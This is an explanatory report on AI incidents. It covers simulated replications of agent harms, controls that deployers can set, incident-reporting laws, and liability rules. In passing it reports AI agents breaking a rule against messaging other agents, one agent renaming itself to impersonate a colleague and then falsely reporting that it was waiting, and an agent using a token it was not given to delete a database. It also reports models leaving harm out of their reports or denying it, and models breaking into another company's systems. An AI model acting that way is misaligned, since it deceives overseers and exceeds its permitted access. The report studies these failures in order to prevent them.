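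A replication of the first stage of the July 2026 Hugging Face incident had a similar result. The researchers gave some agents an impossible task and listed a shared message board in their settings, and 11 of the 35 agents that couldn't finish posted requests for help on it. When the settings listed a read-only copy instead, none of 70 agents posted. In a separate run, 39 of 50 agents messaged other agents despite a rule against it.

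The researchers also restarted 208 harmful sessions from the first harmful step, making a single edit each time and letting the model choose again. In 118 sessions, at least one edit cut the harm by half or more. The most common causes were that the task had asked for the harmful step and that the agent had never seen the hazard. In 62 of the 118 sessions, two or more different edits each worked, so a coder who had to name one root cause would have been choosing among several correct answers.

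Tracking where data came from and asking a simulated user to confirm actions were the only two safeguards the researchers tested that prevented all harm. The simulated user approved only what the task had asked for, but real users sometimes misunderstand what they approve, as Alexey Grigorev did. The result for user confirmation therefore shows only what a perfect reviewer could prevent.

### What simulated incidents cannot show

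The rebuilt incidents are only as accurate as the reports behind them, which rarely include the agent's standing instructions or the earlier conversation, so the builders filled the gaps with neutral defaults. Another AI model rebuilt 11 of the incidents without seeing the first versions, and the two versions agreed on whether the harm recurred in only six. In seven of the replications that produced harm, the control differed in more than the hazard. Twelve replications never produced the harm, including a version of a deletion with Terraform, the program involved at DataTalks.Club. Wang and colleagues don't conclude that those reports are false, because most of them omit what led up to the harmful step.

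The harm rates also don't show how often harm occurs in the real world, because the researchers chose situations where something had already gone wrong. An agent that deletes the database in half of the Replit sessions may do so extremely rarely in ordinary work, where few projects have the same conditions.

The method tests what an agent does with tools, so it strengthens the evidence on commerce, especially on controls. It offers almost nothing on fraud or mental health, because it can't reproduce a finance employee believing a fake video call or a teenager confiding in a chatbot for months. Researchers could simulate the chatbot's side of such a conversation, but a simulated user's crisis would reflect only what its designer assumed about people.

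### Who bears the harm

The weak controls in all three areas might exist because the people who could prevent the harm often don't bear its cost, so they have less reason to pay for prevention. Economists call such costs externalities.

The evidence for this idea is strongest in fraud. According to Reuters' account of Meta's internal documents, the company earned money from advertisers it suspected of fraud, while the victims bore the losses. Meta disputes parts of that account, but its documents are evidence about the company's decisions, and most incident reports lack such evidence.

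In mental health the idea is plausible but mostly untested. A developer gains when people enjoy a chatbot and keep using it, while users and their families suffer if it feeds a delusion. Suzanne Adams died, although it was her son who had been using ChatGPT. But the claim that companies knowingly put engagement ahead of safety comes largely from plaintiffs. OpenAI also withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days, although many users in its trial had liked it, so concern for reputation or conscience can evidently counteract the incentive.

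Li and colleagues found that most generative AI incidents harmed people who hadn't used the system. This also fits the explanation, but it doesn't show why anyone left out a safeguard. A better test would be to make the party that controls a safeguard pay for the harm, then see whether the harm falls. Britain's rule that banks must reimburse many fraud victims comes close, but too much else changed at the same time to isolate its effect.

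The commerce cases fit this pattern least well. Air Canada's customer and McHire's applicants bore risks that the companies could have prevented. But the founders of PocketOS and DataTalks.Club stood to lose their own organisations' data, so they had good reason to protect it. They did not accurately understand what their agents could access.

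## What organisations that deploy AI can do

The founders of PocketOS and DataTalks.Club could have checked what their coding agents had access to before letting them start work. Most deployers cannot retrain the model they use, but they decide what job it does, what it can access and who deals with its mistakes. The table lists these decisions in the order a deployer has to make them.

| Decision | Main cause it addresses | Evidence that it helps |
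|---|---|---|
| Whether to use AI for the task | Poor design, including a bad choice of setting | Weak, from individual cases |
| Who owns the outcome | Weak controls | Weak, from individual cases |
| What the system may do alone | Weak controls | Strong for agents |
| How to test it in its real setting | Model error, poor design | Moderate |
| How to watch it | Overtrust | Mixed, depending on the reviewer's conditions |
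| How to stop it and repair the harm | Weak controls | Weak |

### Whether to use AI for the task

Before releasing a system, a deployer can do an impact assessment to work out whom it could harm and how, ideally by asking those people. Hoffmann recommends an assessment for each new use, mainly to catch harm from systems that work as intended.

In 2016, for example, Chicago's police department introduced ShotSpotter, which listens for gunfire. According to a 2024 evaluation that Hoffmann cites, it led to about 70 dispatches a day. Officers took longer to reach people who had called 911 and were less likely to make an arrest. A more accurate detector would only partly have solved this, because an officer checking on a noise can't answer another call. Asking beforehand which calls would have to wait might have revealed the problem.

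Hoffmann doesn't test whether assessments prevent harm, and a manager could fill one in after deciding to deploy the system. An assessment is more likely to matter if it compares the AI system with the current way of doing the job and with simpler software, and if the deployer is willing to drop the project.

### Context and capability

Many policies judge a system's danger by its capabilities, using the computing power used to train it as a proxy. Hoffmann argues that context and governance matter more. In the incidents behind this argument, the harm often came from simple systems, such as the Arkansas algorithm that miscalculated disabled people's care hours.

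These cases are good evidence that simple systems need oversight too, but poor evidence for Hoffmann's stronger claim that the risk of harm "correlates only weakly with model capabilities". Hoffmann did not measure capability or how many organisations used each kind of system, and simple systems have had many more years to cause incidents.

In the ROGUE-AI replications, the situation explained far more of the variation in harm than the choice of model did, which supports Hoffmann. But the researchers tested every model in the same situations, whereas companies tend to give more capable models more to do. For example, current agents can pay refunds, which the chatbot that misled Jake Moffatt in 2022 could only describe.

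A capable agent can also get past a limit that worked only because nobody had looked hard for a way around it, as the PocketOS agent did when it used a token it had not been given. Hoffmann's report came out in October 2025, before the deletions at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club.

When a deployer is choosing between two current models for the same job, the setting probably still matters more than which one it picks. Greater capability can even help, because some mistakes in the replications occurred only with older or weaker models. But a deployer that upgrades its model or gives it a new tool should repeat the assessment, because the old limits may no longer hold.

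### Who owns the outcome

Each AI system should have one named owner who hears about its mistakes and has the authority to change it or switch it off. At Air Canada, a representative agreed that the chatbot had misled Moffatt, but the airline still didn't pay. The evidence for naming an owner is mostly examples like this one. ISACA also recommends it, but ISACA certifies people who do this kind of work, so it may benefit from the recommendation.

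The owner also needs some control over suppliers. The supplier of Tessa, a chatbot used by the eating-disorder charity NEDA, upgraded it to a generative chatbot and said the contract allowed this. The contract should have required the charity's approval before users saw the new version. Deployers should also ask for access to logs, a deadline for reporting incidents and a clear statement of who pays for mistakes. ISACA suggests asking where models run and what data the supplier keeps. A small business can rarely change a large supplier's terms, but it can compare suppliers on these points before it pays.

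### What the system may do alone

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three ways to involve people in AI decisions. A person can approve every decision, watch the system and step in when something looks wrong, or set its goals and review overall results. Approval is the strictest, but people with too much to approve stop checking properly. People who only watch lose concentration, and people who review overall results notice harm to individuals late. The book recommends combining the three according to the stakes, with individual approval for large sums or vulnerable people.

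Whether an action can be undone matters as much as its size. The best evidence is for software-enforced limits, which held in the ROGUE-AI experiments, while written rules often failed.

### How to test it in its real setting

In a staged release, the deployer first runs the system on old cases for which staff know the right answer. The system then works on live cases while staff still make the decisions, and only later decides a few low-value cases itself.

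The second stage would probably have exposed the error in Arkansas. Many people's care hours fell drastically even though their needs hadn't changed since the previous year. Comparing the old and new hours before the switch would have revealed these cuts.

A trial can detect only the problems it measures. OpenAI's trial of the flattering GPT-4o update measured whether users liked the model, and they did. Deployers should therefore decide before a trial which results would stop the release.

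Small trials also miss rare harm. If a system makes no serious mistake in *n* independent cases, its true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. After 300 cases without a serious mistake, that upper limit is about 1 percent. A company that expects 10,000 cases a year therefore can't rule out 100 serious mistakes a year, and it needs to limit how much damage each one can do.

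### When a human reviewer catches errors

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* sets out five conditions for useful human review. Reviewers need to be able to do the task without the machine, have enough time, see the evidence, record their own judgement before they see the machine's, and practise on planted errors. Planted errors also show how well the review works. If a manager plants 20 wrong refunds in a week's work and the reviewer catches six, the review is catching roughly 30 percent of such errors.

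Human review can work well when the evidence is easy to check. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested people who reviewed requests for default judgments, which are rulings against people who haven't responded to a lawsuit. When an AI assistant with citations helped them check facts in the documents, they made 62 percent fewer errors about the balance of a debt and 48 percent fewer about the debtor's address, and most checks took less time. Checking these facts is easier than diagnosing a patient, because a reviewer can look up the cited passage.

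Reviewers also have to see the right cases, as *Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on payments in SNAP, the American food aid programme. When staff reviewed only the cases that AI had flagged, 17 to 21 jurisdictions reached the study's target, depending on how many errors the AI detected. When staff also did ordinary reviews of unflagged cases, 25 to 27 reached it. The extra reviews helped because staff who see only flagged cases can't correct the errors that the AI missed, though a real office might get different results.

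Some reviewers mainly take the blame for mistakes. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that only look like human control, for instance because the reviewer lacks time, expertise or authority. Suppose an employee has to approve 400 refunds in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each. If a bad refund gets through, the log shows the employee's name, and the manager who set the quota can call it human error. Such a review may make things worse if colleagues stop checking because they think somebody else has.

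### What to watch and record

AI agents often leave signs of trouble before they fail. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72 percent of the runs, the record contained evidence that contradicted the mistake before the failure, and in 88 percent of those runs, no agent acted on it.

In another documented case, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, a question. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

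The researchers conclude that independent checkers reading the unused evidence could have caught many of the errors. This conclusion comes from an AI model's annotations of past runs, not from a trial of such a checker. Successful runs may also contain ignored warnings, so a checker could raise many false alarms.

Deployers should record near misses as well as harm, because near misses show which controls are working. They can also help estimate how many errors nobody caught. Suppose two people independently check the same month's refunds. One finds 20 errors and the other finds 15, with 10 errors found by both. The second person found half of the errors that the first person found, so the 15 are probably about half of all the errors. That suggests a total of 30, of which the two people found 25 and missed five. If they tend to overlook the same kinds of error, the true number is higher.

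### How to stop it and repair the harm

Staff need to know who may stop the system, how to do it, and what happens to work in progress. Returning an agent to an earlier state is often not enough. Wang and colleagues judged that it would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In the rest, the fault usually lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. A restored agent can also repeat a payment it has already made.

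Stopping an AI system can also go wrong. In 26 of 58 failed runs by one system, a content filter cut off the lead agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Deployers should practise stopping their systems and check what customers receive when they do.

Some mistakes come to light only through complaints, but in Arkansas complaints changed nothing until somebody sued. Hoffmann recommends complaint routes in which a person reviews the decision. The reviewer must be able to reverse it. Somebody should also read the complaints together, because ten similar ones suggest a fault that a single one might not.

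Few organisations seem ready to halt or override their AI systems. ISACA (2026) polled more than 3,400 professionals, and 56 percent didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. Only 12 percent said their organisation had a documented, regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI. ISACA benefits when companies feel unprepared, so these figures warrant some caution.

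Neutral surveys of AI incident processes are hard to find. The closest is probably the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026). According to a summary on Alston Privacy, a law firm's blog, about a third of businesses were using, adopting or considering AI. Of these, 24 percent had cyber security practices for its risks, and a third had no plans to introduce any. The 24 percent is probably lower because it includes businesses that were only considering AI, which had less reason to have such practices.

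Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) covers 2,972 companies, mostly through their public documents. Only 12.4 percent reported a policy to ensure that a human oversees AI systems, 72 percent reported no AI impact assessment of any kind, and 2.3 percent showed evidence of a way for employees to complain about AI. Some companies surely have procedures they don't publish. General policies are more common, and they cost much less than a tested way to switch a system off. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cites figures showing that only 11 percent of businesses had no responsible AI policy in 2025.

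### What organisations did after incidents

Popchanovska and colleagues studied what organisations, courts and regulators reportedly did after AI incidents. Their sample included 1,200 entries from the AI Incident Database, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 7,027 from the OECD's monitor. They sorted the responses into 32 types under eight categories:

- governance and oversight
- technical and security measures
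- operational processes, such as testing and investigation
- transparency and accountability
- restrictions on the system
- legal and regulatory action
- financial and market measures
- avoidance and denial

Each entry could have up to five labels. The table shows how common some of the responses were, given as a range because the three collections differ.

| Response | Share of classified entries |
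|---|---|
| Legal or regulatory action | 34–45% |
| Investigating the incident | 30–43% |
| Restricting or withdrawing the system | 20–25% |
| Financial or market measures, such as compensation | 13–16% |
| Training, or support for people affected | 11–17% |
| Avoidance or denial | 3–4% |

Denial is probably more common than it looks, because a company that keeps quiet rarely makes the news. Lawsuits, however, attract more coverage than quiet repairs. The labels also involve a lot of judgement. Two people who independently coded 300 entries chose identical sets of labels for only 81.

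The study doesn't show which responses work, but it helps distinguish preventing future harm from compensating people already harmed, which companies easily confuse. Updating Air Canada's chatbot might have protected later customers but would not have repaid Moffatt.

### A refund agent for a small shop

Suppose an online kitchenware shop gets 600 refund requests a month. Staff spend five minutes on each, or 50 hours in total, and the owner is considering an AI agent.

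At a shop that uses AI to help with refunds, ordinary software could issue many of them as soon as the warehouse scans a returned parcel. The shop needs AI only to understand customers' messages, find the right order and explain the outcome. It therefore lets fixed code decide whether an item qualifies for a refund. It also makes the operations manager responsible for the whole system.

| Part of the plan | The shop's rule |
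|---|---|
| The agent may | Read orders and return records, quote the written policy, and refund up to £50 to the original payment card |
| The agent may not | Pay a different card or account, change customer details, or make exceptions |
| Limits | One refund per item, and £600 a day in total |
| A person decides | Refunds over £50, disputed refusals, items the customer hasn't sent back, and reports of injury or fraud |
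| Weekly check | The manager reviews 30 of the agent's decisions at random, including refusals |
| Stopping rule | The agent stops at the daily limit, after any payment to the wrong person, or after three errors in a weekly check |

The payment system enforces the limits, so a customer can't get past them by persuading the agent. Paying only the original card also makes the agent less useful to an impostor. To prevent duplicate payments, the system should check the order and item number. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent rewrites its request when it retries, so a system that looks for identical requests may miss the duplicate.

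If 450 of the requests are for £50 or less, with an average of £25, the agent will normally pay out about £375 a day. The £600 limit leaves room for busy days. A sudden failure can cost the shop at most £600, because the agent stays off until the manager restarts it.

The weekly check is meant to catch slower failures. The manager stops the agent after finding three or more errors in a week. If each decision has a 2 percent chance of being wrong, this will happen in only about 2 percent of weeks, so false alarms are rare. If the chance is 15 percent, it will happen in about 85 percent of weeks. At 5 percent, it will happen in only about 19 percent of weeks, so the manager should also add up the results over several months.

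When an AI system handles refunds, its refusals need as much attention as its payments. A wrong refund will probably show up in the shop's accounts as a loss, but staff are unlikely to notice a wrong refusal unless they check, because the shop keeps money it owed the customer.

For the first month, staff decide every case as before and compare their decisions with the agent's. The agent then pays refunds of up to £20. If there are few errors, the manager raises the limit to £50 after another month.

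Once the agent is fully running, staff still handle 150 large requests a month and the manager checks about 130 decisions, which takes about 23 hours. The shop saves about 27 hours, not counting disputes or the cost of the software. A shop with 60 requests a month would probably do better without the agent.

When the agent stops, new requests go to a staff inbox, and the manager checks which payments went through before restarting it. If the agent gave one customer a wrong answer, the manager looks for others who got the same answer and pays them too, without waiting for complaints. If the supplier changes the model, staff go back to deciding every case until they have compared enough of the new model's decisions with their own.

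## Reporting duties and liability

A shop that checks its refund agent every week protects its own customers, but it normally doesn't share what it learns from mistakes. Governments can spread that knowledge by requiring organisations to report incidents. They can also decide who pays for the harm, which gives companies a reason to prevent it even if nobody reads the reports.

### Who has to report, to whom and how fast

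*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that in July 2025 only China and the EU required incident reports on general-purpose AI, the kind of model behind ChatGPT. By October 2026 California, New York and Illinois had passed laws for the most powerful models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The table compares the main rules with the OECD's voluntary framework.

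| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Developers of high-risk systems | National market surveillance authorities | 15 days, 10 after a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | August 2025 |
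| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| OECD framework | Anyone who chooses to | Whoever collects the reports | None | Voluntary |

In the EU, an AI system is high-risk if it has a use listed in the AI Act, such as screening job applicants or scoring credit, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses and August 2027 for regulated products. In July 2026 an amendment postponed both dates, partly because technical standards were late (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).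 Systems with listed uses that are already on the market by 2 December 2027 are mostly exempt unless someone substantially modifies them.

Article 73 covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) applies a but-for test, under which an AI system caused the harm if the harm would probably not have happened without it. The cause can be indirect, as when a wrong analysis of a scan misleads a doctor, so the test would cover many cases of overtrust. But the draft excludes harm from users' "unexpected errors", and a developer could try to use this exception for mistakes that its product's design made likely.

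After a report, the developer must investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that might hide the cause. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must tell the developer immediately, which the draft interprets as within 24 hours.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires much less. A report needs only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. It doesn't need to explain the cause. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and the state will publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027. Researchers will probably learn little from it about which controls failed.

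SB 53 applies to four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- somebody steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
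- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

New York uses the same criteria, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation in California, while in New York it rises to $3 million after the first violation. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) says that a new state office called DIGIT will receive New York's reports and can add transparency requirements.

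The OECD framework is a voluntary, shared format for describing AI incidents. It has 29 criteria, narrowed from an initial 88, and seven of them are mandatory for anyone who uses it. The mandatory criteria include the type of harm, its severity and the connection between the AI system and the incident. If governments adopted the framework, they could at least compare their records.

### Three incidents tested against the rules

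Suppose three incidents happened where the rules apply, after all the rules had taken effect: the deletion of PocketOS's database, the deepfake fraud at Arup, and a teenager's suicide after months of conversation with ChatGPT.

| Rule | Database deletion | Deepfake fraud | Chatbot-related death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 73 | No | No | No |
| Article 55 | Probably not | No | Probably, if the developer accepts the link |
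| SB 53 and RAISE | No | No | Almost certainly not |
| OECD framework | Fits, but optional | Fits, but optional | Fits, but optional |

Article 73 doesn't cover any of the three because coding agents, deepfake generators and general chatbots aren't normally on the high-risk list, however severe the harm they cause. The list also exempts software that detects financial fraud, so a bank whose detector missed the Arup transfers wouldn't have to report the failure under Article 73 either.

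Article 55 is more likely to cover the death, because it applies to the models themselves, whatever they are used for. But the AI Act defines a "serious incident" only for AI systems, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out, and "property" in that definition seems to mean physical objects, which would exclude deleted data and stolen money. The Commission also wants reports of serious cybersecurity breaches, but an agent that mistakenly deletes its own user's data doesn't fit that category well.

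A death is reportable if the model directly or indirectly led to it. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death, and a developer that denies causing a death may conclude that it has nothing to report. The rule would work better if credible evidence of a link were enough to require a report, because the developer has the chat logs and the authorities don't.

The fraud falls well outside SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Arup lost about $25.6 million, less than 3 percent of the $1 billion threshold, and human criminals were in charge throughout. The deletion injured nobody, and the third case involved one death, far below the threshold for a catastrophe. A chatbot that agrees with a suicidal user is also hardly a "loss of control" in the ordinary sense.

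The two state laws were meant to give early warning of disasters, so they will add almost nothing to the record of fraud, commercial losses and mental health crises. Other laws may fill part of the gap. For example, if PocketOS's database had held European customers' bookings, EU data protection law might have required a report within 72 hours, because the loss of personal data can count as a breach. That report wouldn't necessarily have mentioned an AI agent.

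### Reporting beyond frontier models

Both state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with fewer, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). So the model behind the PocketOS deletion, Claude Opus 4.6, may not have been a frontier model under either law. California encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models but doesn't require it.

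*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that New York should consider a system's autonomy, tools and deployment setting, and that reporting should cover the whole supply chain. When a company runs an open model on its own computers, the developer can't see what goes wrong, so a reporting duty that falls only on the developer produces no report. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that freely available models running locally could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads.

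The proposal would probably cover the PocketOS case, where the customer, the maker of the coding tool and the hosting company each held part of the evidence. It could also cover the chatbot death, depending on which settings the state chose. The fraud is harder to cover because the criminals used the AI themselves and won't report it. The bank or the employer would have to report it, and they may never learn which software made the fake.

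Matias and Zhang also warn that no standards exist for reporting AI incidents or analysing them afterwards, and that training can give models an incentive to mislead investigators. The rebuilt agent incidents support the second warning, since one model often left the harm out of its final message or denied it. Better standards could matter as much as a wider duty to report, because more reports with only a "short and plain" description would still not show why the harm happened.

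California is already reconsidering its law. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, an executive order called for a new definition of the incidents that developers must report. LawAI recommends covering events such as a model's escape from its developer's controls, even if no harm results, and giving the state power to investigate. This would cover another incident like the one at Hugging Face, but it would probably not cover one like Arup's. It might not cover one like PocketOS's either, because the agent there got past its customer's controls rather than its developer's.

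The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, could replace much of this. It would set national standards for incident reporting, with requirements that depend on the developer's size (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). It too concentrates on the most advanced models.

### Burdens, trivial reports and silence

Companies object to the burden of reporting. When California was considering SB 53, Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association criticised its "vague disclosure and reporting mandates", which he said would add operational burdens (Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025)). Few incidents qualify for reporting, so the burden of the incident reports themselves looks small. The objection is stronger in Europe. The law firm Latham & Watkins describes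 the EU's draft reporting form as extensive, and fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A small company that sells one hiring tool has to meet the same deadlines as a large company.

A broader duty could also overwhelm regulators with trivial reports. OpenAI estimated that about 1.2 million users a week had conversations showing signs of suicidal planning in October 2025. If it had to report every one of them, and an official spent ten minutes on each report, reading one week's reports would take 200,000 hours, the full working week of 5,000 people. The European Commission uses the word "serious" as a filter for this reason, and its draft would limit reports about fundamental rights to significant, large-scale interference.

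But a high threshold excludes near misses and small harms, which can reveal a fault before it kills someone. A sensible compromise would be to require individual reports for deaths and other serious harm, and regular totals for the rest. A regulator could then ask for details when a total suddenly rises.

The most serious objection to a reporting duty is that it could discourage companies from looking for incidents. A company that looks hard finds more of them, and its findings can become evidence in court. The 377 messages that OpenAI's software allegedly flagged are among the strongest parts of the Raine family's complaint. A cautious lawyer might conclude that it is safer not to run such a detector, and fines for missed reports could reinforce that view.

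Vague rules make it easier for companies not to report incidents. LawAI reports that OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face incident but not about one in May 2026, when its agents flooded a registry of Ruby software with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. Legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. LawAI proposes a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that a company can't protect itself by not looking for them.

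### What protected reporting achieved in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by inviting pilots to report such events, but many didn't trust the agency that could take away their licences. So in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its staff remove the names and send out alerts about hazards. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA generally won't impose a penalty, but this doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

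The system has received more than two million reports, which is good evidence that people will admit mistakes when it is safe. It is harder to show how many lives the system has saved, because aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same decades. NASA also warns that the reports can't measure how often a problem occurs, since pilots choose whether to send them. The AI incident collections have the same selection bias, and protection from punishment doesn't remove it.

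Coding agents are the best candidates for a similar system, because many businesses use the same few tools and most people who lose their own data have little reason to hide the technical details. Alexey Grigorev lost his database and its visible backups together in February 2026, and PocketOS lost its database and backups in the same way two months later. Grigorev published what had happened, but nobody was responsible for turning his account into a warning for every hosting company.

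The analogy to aviation is much weaker for chatbots and fraud. Pilots know when they have had a near miss, and they want the hazard fixed because it could kill them. A chatbot's developer isn't in danger from the product and may not notice when a user is. Users with delusions can't be expected to file a report, and criminals won't report their own fraud.

After a plane crash, independent investigators can demand evidence, and flight recorders preserve it. LawAI suggests a "safe harbor" from sanctions for AI developers that report incidents, and wants developers to preserve evidence of an incident for five years. Both ideas are reasonable for near misses. Extending the safe harbor to deaths would go further than aviation does, and it could leave bereaved families without a remedy.

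### Whether a chatbot is a product

In American law, somebody harmed by a service usually has to prove that the provider was careless. Somebody harmed by a product can sue over a defect, and the maker can be liable for some defects even if it was careful. Lawyers therefore argue about whether a chatbot is a product or a service.

Courts have long been reluctant to treat words as products. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled against two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia and eating poisonous mushrooms. The court held that product liability did not extend to the ideas in a book. A company could argue that the same rule applies to a chatbot's answers.

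In the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death, Judge Conway treated Character.AI as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. Claims about a missing age check or a way of keeping users in conversation fairly clearly concern the app. Flattery is harder to classify, since it is both a result of training and a property of the words. Because the case settled, no higher court will review her ruling in it, and other judges are free to disagree with it.

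Ordinary negligence can also be enough for liability. A tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's wrong answer, for example. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute that the system caused the harm at all.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that go on sale or into service after 9 December 2026. The injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. These evidence rules may be the most important change for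 a family that has never seen the chat logs.

The directive would help in only one of the three test cases. It covers death and medically recognised psychological harm, so the teenager's family could sue, although they would still need to show that a defect was likely. PocketOS could not sue, because only individuals can claim and the directive excludes data used for professional purposes. Arup could not sue either, and even an individual who lost savings to a deepfake would have no claim, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses. These victims would have to rely on contracts, negligence or special payment rules.

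### Companion-chatbot laws

Lawsuits come after the harm, so some states have also set rules for chatbots that people use for company. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It leaves out bots used only for customer service. Operators have to:

- disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could be misled
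- maintain and publish a procedure for handling suicidal thoughts, including referrals to crisis services
- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human
- take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for those minors or telling them to engage in sexual conduct

A person injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. New York has had a law with similar reminders and crisis procedures since November 2025.

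The evidence on how chatbots do harm suggests that these requirements are too narrow. Users in the best-known cases generally knew they were talking to software, and in experiments, general warnings have done little to reduce overtrust. A company could make every required referral and its chatbot could still harm users in the rest of the conversation. A rise in the annual count could mean either that more users were in distress or that detection had improved. Counting how often users accepted help, or how often the chatbot encouraged self-harm in tests, would be more informative.

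The right to sue may matter more than the reminders, but it could also make companies too cautious. Ending every conversation about suicide might be the cheapest way to avoid a lawsuit. Developers of careful treatment chatbots might also give up, since their patients are at higher risk than most users. There is little evidence yet on how often either happens. Courts could reduce the danger by asking whether a safer design was available, because a developer that tested its chatbot and had people watching for emergencies would then have a good defence.

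### Making payment firms reimburse victims

Britain's fraud rule places the cost on the firms that move the money, which avoids the argument about products. Since October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse consumers, very small businesses and small charities tricked into sending a domestic bank transfer, whether or not the criminal used AI. The maximum is £85,000 per claim, and the sending and receiving firms each pay half. A firm can refuse if the customer was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable.

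Arup would get nothing under this rule because it is too large. Someone who sent savings to a fake trading platform would often be covered. But the rule excludes transfers to an account the victim controls, so it usually doesn't help a person who moves money into their own cryptocurrency wallet and loses it from there.

Early figures from Britain's Payment Systems Regulator show that firms returned between 85 and 90 percent of the money lost in cases covered by the rule. This is good evidence that the rule compensates victims, but not that it prevents fraud. Total payment fraud losses rose by 4 percent in 2025, the rule's first full year, and nobody knows what they would have been without it. Critics also feared that customers would become careless once they expected a refund, and the total doesn't show whether they did.

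The rule could change a bank's decisions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten out of a million payments are fraudulent, at £5,000 each, and that a new check would cost £30,000 and prevent £40,000 of the £50,000 in losses.

| Who bears the loss | What the sending bank saves | Worth £30,000 to the bank? |
|---|---|---|
| The customer | £0 | No |
| The sending bank | £40,000 | Yes |
| Both banks equally | £20,000 | No |

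The even split therefore weakens the sending bank's incentive, but it gives the receiving bank a reason to look for accounts that criminals use to collect money. The two banks together would gain from the check, so they might agree to share its cost.

The British rule also leaves out the platforms where many scams begin. A bank can't remove content impersonating Mark Carney from Facebook, and Meta doesn't contribute to the refund. In November 2025 EU negotiators agreed that a platform that knew about fraudulent content and failed to remove it would have to compensate the payment firm that had refunded the victim. Because liability would depend on what the platform knew, this rule too could discourage a company from looking for fraud, unless reports from banks and victims are enough to establish that it knew.
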